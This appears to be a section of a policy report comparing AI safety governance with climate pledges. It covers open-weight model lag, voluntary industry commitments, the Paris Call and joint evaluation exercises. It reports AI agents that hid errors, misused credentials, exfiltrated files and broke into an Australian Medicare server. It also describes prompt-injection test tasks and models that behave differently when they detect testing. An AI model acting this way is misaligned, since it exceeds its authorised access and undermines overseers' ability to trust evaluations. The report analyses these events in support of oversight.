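The lag is also longer for hacking than for general ability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Raschka puts only 95 days behind in general ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so about 20 times. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

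Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it performed about as well on three harder simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June, which implies a lag of about five months. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI thinks the gap has roughly held since July, so open models are advancing at about the same pace as closed ones.

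Publishing a model's weights increases the number of people whose conduct affects safety. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, retrain it for a new purpose or remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Hardware still limits who can do this. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs far more than a home computer. Those able to run such a model are more likely to be companies, governments and organised criminals than lone individuals, though many people could rent access from one of them.

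With enough such groups, the frontier would have a long tail too. In an invented example, a thousand groups with an annual hazard of 0.00005 each would add 0.05 to the world's total, as much as the five developers in the earlier example of adding hazards. Most countries would have at least one such group, so their governments would have a hazard to reduce.

Climate plans last five years, while estimates of the lag before a frontier capability becomes publicly available range from three to ten months. A capability that only one developer had at the start of a five-year round could therefore be publicly available for more than four of those years. A list of the relevant countries drawn up at the start would be out of date well before the first review.

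This tail would still differ from the tail of small emitters in two ways. First, the groups in it would be using models that are months old, so they could add to known dangers but would not be the first to meet new ones. Developing a more capable model would still take computing power that few of them have. Second, the tail would depend on a few companies' decisions to publish weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. The model still matched Anthropic's June model in AISI's tests, so plenty of its hacking skill remained. But Moonshot's decision affects every copy that people download, at least until somebody retrains the model on such data, whereas no oil company could make all the world's cars less harmful with a single decision.

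The leaders may also have some control over how fast the followers advance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's work, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A slowdown by the leaders would slow the followers too if they depend on distillation, but would let them catch up if they mostly rely on their own research.

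### Incidents at one developer

The incidents that AI agents caused in 2026 give some idea of how harm from a frontier developer starts. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or visiting websites. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

OpenAI disclosed six of the cases in September, in the first reports under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). All six involved unreleased models in training or testing. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, describes models that hid errors, misused login credentials and moved files onto the internet. Four more cases followed in October and involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI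 rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

The best-documented case is a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) compiles a timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account. On 18 June, an OpenAI model found that a Medicare statistics server would run instructions sent through its public reporting page, with no account or password. The model reached four government systems. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and testing records, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. The agency that runs Medicare notified Australia's cyber-intelligence service five days later.

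The damage was small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent read both public and non-public files, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

The breach illustrates how little a country without a frontier developer can do about the source of such harm. Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested the model, and it did not learn of the breach for nearly three months.

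Australia could have fixed its server. The breach required both an agent that tried to get in and a server with a weakness it could exploit. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some agent attacks a given system, and a 50% chance that the attack succeeds. The chance of a breach is then 5%, and halving either number reduces it to 2.5%. The two improvements are equally good for Australia, but a more careful developer makes every country's systems safer, while a better server protects only its owner. Any country can therefore contribute by improving its defences, but mostly to its own safety.

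The 19 cases provide much less evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. None came close to one. If every such incident had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe, 19 incidents without one would rule out only chances above about 15%, with 95% confidence. Almost everyone would guess that the true chance is far lower, but they would have to base that guess on something other than this count.

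The cases also do not show that OpenAI is more dangerous than its rivals. OpenAI searched its records and published what it found, whereas a developer that never searched would have fewer cases to publish. OpenAI also chooses what to disclose and when. On 6 October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more cases would follow but that none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). The two cases that OpenAI rated critical appeared ten days later. Outsiders cannot independently check whether the published cases are the worst ones.

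The dates of the cases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The cluster in May and June may mean that the agents behaved worse in those months or only that OpenAI examined those months more closely. The count of nineteen cases also doesn't show whether incidents were alarmingly common or very rare, because that depends on how many tasks the agents carried out.

### Harm from many users

Losses from fraud add up much more like emissions. Suppose a thousand criminal groups each use AI to steal $1 million a year. If the police shut down any hundred of them, losses fall from $1 billion to $900 million, provided the other groups do not defraud those victims instead. Half the effort would prevent about half as much loss. Losses can also be measured in a common unit, money, but victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI, so ordinary crime statistics are of little help in estimating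 how much of the total AI has caused.

Fraud also has a version of carbon leakage. When one country's banks get better at blocking suspicious payments, criminals can turn to customers in another. A country's effort may then protect its own citizens without reducing the world's losses by the same amount.

Influence campaigns, in which governments or other groups use fake accounts and articles to sway opinion abroad, fit the pattern less well. Many reach hardly anyone, so stopping half of them may prevent very little harm. One that reaches millions just before a close election could do more harm than hundreds of others combined. The slower effect of these campaigns on public trust is an example of accumulative risk.

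Fraud and influence campaigns come from people who choose to misuse a model, whereas in the Medicare case the model broke in during its own developer's work. The company that runs a closed model can shut down a fraudster's account, so a few developers can still prevent a large part of the harm from many users. They can't block anyone who runs an open-weight model on private servers. As open-weight models improve, more of the work of stopping fraud and influence campaigns will fall to banks, online platforms and police forces, which every country has.

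## The record of climate and AI pledges

Governments have made climate pledges since the 1990s, and AI companies have made safety pledges since 2023. Outsiders can check a climate pledge against a country's emissions, but they have mostly had to assess AI safety pledges by scoring what companies publish about themselves.

### How far climate pledges fall short

Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the emissions cuts that countries have pledged with the cuts needed to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement. It also estimates how much the world will have warmed by 2100. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) gives the latest estimates, from October 2026, as 2.8°C if governments continue their current policies and 2.6°C if they deliver every pledge.

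Both figures were higher when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* (2025).

| Projected warming by 2100 | Around 2015 | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | just below 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Countries deliver all their pledges | 3–3.5°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

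The 2025 figure for pledges is a range because some countries made part of their pledge conditional on outside support. Warming would reach 2.3°C with that support and 2.5°C without it.

Even if countries fulfilled their pledges, the world would remain far from the treaty's goals. Carbon Brief reports that current pledges would cut global emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C, on which warming first peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, requires a cut of 45%, so the pledges promise only a quarter to a third of that cut. UNEP's executive summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the cut needed to stay below 2°C at 24%, which the pledges would also miss.

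Many governments are also late in setting climate targets or not on track to meet them. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) found that only 60 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the end of September 2025. The share of countries with new plans has since risen to about two thirds. UNEP also found that the G20, a group of large economies that produces about three quarters of the world's emissions, was not collectively on track for its 2030 targets. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 gigatonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 gigatonnes.

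Governments can still make up for a missed round of pledges, but the longer they wait, the faster they have to cut emissions. From 2019, they could have limited any overshoot of 1.5°C to less than 0.1°C by cutting emissions by an average of 5.0% a year. They now need to cut them by 5.7% a year, even for a path with a much larger overshoot.

### Whether the pledges helped

The same projections can also be read more hopefully, because expected warming under current policies has fallen by about a degree since 2015. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Net-zero pledges covered none of the world's emissions in 2015 and about 70% by 2025, according to IISD.

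It is much harder to say how much of this governments would have done without the Paris Agreement. Solar panels became so cheap that many countries had reason to install them anyway, although earlier subsidies helped lower the price. A government may also pledge only what it already expects to achieve, a doubt Arce and Sandler raised about the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur. Some of the improvement also comes from changes in method, which account for a third of the 0.3°C by which UNEP lowered its projections in 2025.

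UNEP says there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. This evidence supports pledges only indirectly, because pledges help to the extent that they lead governments to adopt policies they would not have adopted otherwise. The projected benefit is also small, since governments would avoid only another 0.2°C of warming if they went from their current policies to delivering everything they have promised.

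The climate pledges probably did some good, though nobody can say exactly how much. Because warming depends on cumulative emissions, even a small reduction was worth having.

### The American withdrawal

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Anne Olhoff, lead author of UNEP's 2026 report, told the Associated Press that the change in American policy would probably add 0.1°C to global temperatures by the end of the century. UNEP attributes this year's higher projection to the withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions.

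The United States' withdrawal removed about a quarter of the emissions cut that countries had promised for 2035. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* reports UNEP's calculation that the pledges available in 2025 would reduce emissions in 2035 to 12–15% below their 2019 level, or 9–11% without the United States.

A country that withdraws a climate pledge does not necessarily emit more. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. But the Global Carbon Project expects the country's fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 1.3% in 2026, its first year outside the treaty. American states, companies and households still make decisions that affect emissions, and researchers still measure those emissions whether or not the federal government reports them. Other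 governments know roughly how much they would have to add to replace the American contribution, but they have shown little sign of doing so.

### Binding targets and promises of money

Kyoto's binding targets produced better compliance but covered fewer emissions. In a 2016 study, Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied, nine of them by using emissions credits from elsewhere. Much of this compliance took little effort, because heavy industry in the former communist countries had collapsed before governments negotiated the protocol. Canada, which was going to miss its target, withdrew. Global emissions kept rising because the United States stayed out and fast-growing developing countries had no targets.

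Rich countries missed their 2020 target of $100 billion a year in climate finance. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that tracks this money, counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $115.9 billion in 2022, the first year they reached the goal. Oxfam and other critics say the total overstates the help because most of it is loans, which poor countries have to repay. Although the two sides disagree about what to count, both can check the pledge against a specific amount and deadline.

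### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies' early pledges rarely had either. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous flaws before release, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
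- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish their models' capabilities and limitations
- prioritise research on risks to society
- develop AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, which made 16.

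*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

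A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept the promise. The company may have had strong security and kept the details from potential thieves. OpenAI's high score, like its later list of 19 incidents, partly reflects its willingness to publish.

The average score also has no clear relation to risk. Unlike a country that delivers half of its promised emissions cuts, a company that takes half of the promised measures to protect its weights may prevent most thefts or almost none, because a thief needs only one way in. Since the commitments do not set a required level of security, even a company with a full score could have weights that are easy to steal.

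### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four joined later. Their main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

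The deadline had some effect. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the French summit, lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 among those that had just published frameworks, while Google DeepMind had updated an existing one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. All twelve had signed in Seoul, so 60% of the 20 signatories kept the promise to publish, though some published late or released only a draft. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the other eight.

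In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The frameworks scored poorly, between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored 52%. Nearly all of the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or to say which capabilities would make them pause development.

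These scores reflect a stricter standard than compliance with the pledges. The companies had not promised to match the standards of an established industry, and some of the 65 criteria go beyond what they signed. But the missing risk levels and conditions for pausing are close to the centre of the Seoul commitments. Without them, outsiders can't tell when a company has broken its promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous.

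People can also disagree about whether a company has kept a fairly specific promise. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, which call for transparency about testing. The company told *Time* that it was fulfilling the commitments. They set no deadline for such documents and did not specify who would settle the dispute.

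### OpenAI's promise of computing power

The AI pledge that most resembled a climate target came from a single company, OpenAI. In July 2023, it formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the effort over the next four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The promise specified an amount and a period, but OpenAI never published how much computing power it had secured or how much the team used, so outsiders learned of the shortfall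 only from staff.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and owed the team 20. If its supply tripled every year, it would have 900 units two years later, and the team's 20 would be about 2% of them. Many climate pledges instead become harder to meet with growth, because a country that promises to emit 20% less than it did in 2019 has to stay under the same limit as its economy expands.

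### What voluntary pledges can do

Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as an early stage of regulation. Airlines adopted common safety practices before governments wrote them into law, and AI companies could similarly show which precautions work. Voluntary practices can also gain legal force, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent may look at what similar companies do. A precaution that most developers adopt therefore becomes harder for the rest to omit.

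On this view, a 53% score in the second year is a reasonable start. The Seoul commitments offer some support for this view, since lawmakers now have twelve frameworks to compare and borrow from. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier AI both use such frameworks.

Wildeford also says this may not be enough, because companies can abandon a pledge whenever it becomes inconvenient. In 2018 Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in 2025 it dropped the promise, citing competition and international tensions. A company that keeps a demanding pledge may fall behind one that doesn't. Airlines and their regulators had decades to learn from crashes, but AI developers may have only a few years, and some of their failures may leave no chance to learn.

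The risk of losing ground also explains which promises companies kept. Publishing a document requires little of a company and gives rivals almost no advantage. A company that gives up a fifth of its computing power, or names the point at which it will stop, could lose its lead. Climate pledges have a similar weakness, but a country that cuts emissions on its own seldom gives up anything as valuable to it as a lead is to a frontier developer.

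### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Trump administration now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", so the accord also applies to present-day systems. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the companies' commitments the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and describes them as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. Londono sees the framework as largely positive but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

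The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* adds that, by the January date, companies must also have independent committees to review their compliance.

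LaCasse calls the deadlines binding, but reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The deadlines are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments. By early February, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. Whether the audits reduce risk will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, what standard they apply and whether they publish their findings.

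### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call together on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in France. The text appears in both the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It contains three commitments:

1. **Evaluation.** The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
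2. **Responsibility.** Everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and install mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use.
3. **Warning.** The signatories will share information about serious incidents and develop early warning systems. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

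The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Early press reports listed six governments and ten companies. They omitted Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and included the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list.

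The American and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions. Scott (2026) notes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the declaration remains open to new signatories and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce it.

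The Paris Call might have helped in a case like the Medicare breach, since its third commitment is meant to prevent delays like the 84 days OpenAI took to tell the Australian government. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and say they will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no deadline for reporting an incident, and Australia is not a signatory.

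CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had earlier helped to organise an international appeal for "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be used for. The Paris Call contains nothing similar, so a developer could comply with it fully and still train a model that other signatories consider too dangerous.

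The best answer to CeSIA is that the Paris Call relies on national law for enforcement. Its signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the European Union's AI Act already places duties on companies that offer the most capable models, whether or not they signed. This is a fair defence of the Paris Call as a supplement to law, but it also means that the Paris Call adds least where the law is weakest, and it does not oblige its signatories to pass stronger laws.

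### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland. After two months of negotiation, several leading developers agreed to ten principles for AI drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises international conferences. LaCasse names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories.

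The companies agree to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of it. Other principles cover fairness, human dignity and environmental protection. It is unclear whether the principles are binding. They are also too general to measure compliance against, since every company on the list would say its models are already safe, honest and transparent. Their main value may be that Google, which stayed out of the Paris Call, publicly agreed with its rivals that humans should remain in control.

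### Missing emitters and missing developers

The number of signatories to an AI pledge is a poor guide to how much of the frontier it covers. The eight developers below are those that could reasonably count as at or near the frontier.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House deadlines 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
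| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | no |
| Moonshot | no | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no |

Six companies agreed to the White House deadlines, including all five American developers whose computing power Epoch AI estimated. The Paris Call has three times as many signatories but includes only OpenAI and Anthropic from that group. Epoch AI estimates that those two used just under half of the five developers' computing power at the end of 2025. Most of the nine governments have no frontier developer to regulate, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the United Kingdom.

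If countries responsible for half of the world's emissions kept a pledge to cut them by a fifth, global emissions would fall by a tenth, and anyone could calculate how much the countries that made no pledge had failed to contribute. The effect of a pledge covering half of frontier AI development depends on which half it covers.

The five invented developers have annual hazards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, which add up to a risk of 4.9% a year. If all five sign a pledge that halves each signer's hazard, the risk falls to 2.5%. If the most hazardous developer stays out, the risk falls only to 3.4%, which is still a useful reduction. But if that developer has a hazard of 0.20 and the others 0.001 each, the risk falls only from 18.5% to 18.3% when the other four sign. Nobody can measure the hazards of real developers, so nobody knows whether the gaps in the coverage of real pledges are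 mild or severe.

There is some reason to fear the severe kind, because a developer that plans to take large risks has the most to lose from a strict pledge. But companies also stay out for other reasons, such as legal caution or their governments' wishes, and a developer can be careful without signing anything. Google's absence from the Paris Call is poor evidence that it is more dangerous than OpenAI, especially since Google accepted the White House deadlines.

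None of China's leading developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, has signed any of the international pledges. Three Chinese companies signed in Seoul, but they are not among the country's leaders today.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments through a national industry association. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that these resembled the Seoul commitments, with provisions for testing models, protecting data and being more open about what models can do. Chinese and Western developers have therefore made similar promises separately, to different audiences. Neither side has agreed to let the other check that it keeps its promises, so an American developer can learn very little from the Chinese commitments about whether its rivals will match its precautions.

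## Evaluation, standards and resilience as summed contributions

Countries without a frontier developer have no frontier hazard to reduce, but they can test AI models, help write standards and prepare for failures. They could divide this work as they divide emission cuts if each extra unit of effort adds to the total no matter who supplies it, and can replace effort that someone else fails to supply. Cutting a tonne of CO2 meets both conditions wherever it happens.

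### Testing in more languages and settings

Evaluation science means the methods and evidence used to measure what AI models can do and how they behave. Much of it is patient checking, because a model that refuses to help a fraudster in English may help one in Kiswahili, and it may behave differently once it can send emails or move money.

Suppose each of several teams has an independent 20% chance of finding any given flaw in a model. On average, one team finds 20% of the flaws, two find 36% and ten find 89%. Each added team finds fewer new flaws than the last, but the teams are interchangeable. If all ten run identical tests, however, they may all find the same 20%.

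The main international effort to share this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since shifted its focus to the science of measurement, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

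The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, included tests in English and nine other languages, among them Cantonese, Farsi, Malay and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes these tests. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents and involved every member except the United States.

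*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the third exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models each faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests to read a file in which someone had planted an instruction to send the user's money elsewhere. An agent passed if it handled the task safely, for example by refusing to find the passport or ignoring the planted instruction.

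The larger model passed 46% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Scores were slightly higher in English than in the other languages overall, but not consistently. The low scores partly reflect clumsy agents and faulty test tools, because on some tasks an agent failed if it could not work the tools at all. Each model also had only one run per language, so the members treated the exercise mainly as a study of how to test agents.

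The exercise shows what a small institute can add. Members translated about 1,200 tasks and supplied native speakers to grade the answers, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The human graders mattered because the two AI graders were unreliable. One disagreed with them in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Anyone who can recruit Kiswahili speakers could do Kenya's share of the grading, but more testing in French would not replace that work. Each contribution therefore adds to total coverage as long as somebody directs it to a gap.

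### When repetition stops helping

AISI led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office ran these tests with two other members, AISI and Australia. They gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each puzzle in two collections. Uncertainty about the models' success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Seah and colleagues concluded that the last five attempts added little.

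Repetition has limits because it removes only one source of uncertainty. A model's average score depends partly on luck within each puzzle and partly on which puzzles the testers happened to choose. If a is the variance in difficulty between puzzles and b is the variance due to luck, then with N puzzles and k attempts at each,

standard error = √((a + b/k) ÷ N).

If a is 0.15 and b is 0.10, the standard error for 79 puzzles, the size of the larger collection, is 5.6 percentage points with one attempt at each puzzle, 4.6 with five and 4.5 with ten. Doubling the number of puzzles, with five attempts at each, would reduce the error to 3.3 points. A country that writes new puzzles therefore adds far more precision than one that reruns the old ones.

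More tests also can't correct an error they all share. The AI graders tended to be more lenient than people, so a hundred institutes using the same grader would get a precise score that was too favorable. A duplicate test is still useful as a check. For example, Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's grading of the English tasks. A developer would also find it harder to dismiss a result that two governments had reached separately.

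### New methods and unreleased models

Some problems in evaluation need a new idea more than additional effort, because more tests of the same kind would have the same defect. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. They cite an evaluation of an Anthropic model by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. Because the model frequently remarked that it was being tested, Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

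A team that found a way round this problem could solve it for everyone by publishing the method. Some tools already spread this way. The joint hacking tests used a statistical tool from AISI and CAISI's version of one puzzle collection, although the United States took no part in them. More teams trying different ideas improve the chance of a breakthrough, so new methods resemble a better-shot good. But many teams that each lack the necessary staff or computing power cannot replace one that has them.

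Testing a model before its release also requires the developer's permission. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found none with documented access to unreleased models or to the inner workings of closed ones. The projects' results therefore came after the developer had decided to release the model. This is a serious limit, because the first six incidents OpenAI disclosed all involved models it had not yet released.

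According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators need freedom to judge and publish, the ability to run and repeat tests, and a lasting institution to be independent. In all three joint tests, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of them. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the division of labour. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

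Testing does not always need much money either. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of grant-funded time on advanced chips for one study of speech recognition. Sunbird was one of only two projects in the African sample that Adan and colleagues rated as highly independent. Another project had to combine temporary free computing from five providers. Adan and colleagues also found no joint test by the network after July 2025, which suggests that small contributions add up only while somebody keeps organising them.

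The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that frontier developers' safety claims still depend entirely on tests the companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. In September 2026, several company leaders called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators must control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the promised access produce useful results. Whatever the terms, only the developer can grant this access, and testing elsewhere cannot replace it.

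Governments can also keep evaluation methods secret. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Secrecy may stop developers from preparing for the tests, but it prevents other institutes from building on them.

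### What institutes spend

Published budgets give only a rough idea of how unequally the institutes are funded. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, which is less than a tenth of AISI's funding per year. That same year, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the American institute. These are headline figures from different years, and they cover everything the institutes do, so they do not show how much each country spends on work that others can use.

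New contributors keep appearing, and Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) reports that New York is setting up a centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems and train researchers. Such a centre can immediately add to the coverage of public models. Its budget will pay for staff and computing power, but will not give it the right to examine models that companies have yet to release.

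### Shared reports and incident data

The IPCC tells climate negotiators what scientists know. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

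An expert in a neglected field contributes to such a report wherever they work. But the available evidence limits even a perfect summary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that, for most risks, there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* highlights the findings that tests before release do not always predict how a model will behave in use and that developers often keep key information to themselves.

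The Singapore Consensus concerns what researchers should study next. It came out of a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Alibaba has signed none of the international safety pledges, but its researchers still contributed.

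The Consensus looks for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share without losing much. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but exchange safety information. For AI, it proposes areas such as risk assessments, standards for managing risk and ways to verify that others keep their commitments. But more research may not be the main need, since the Consensus also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

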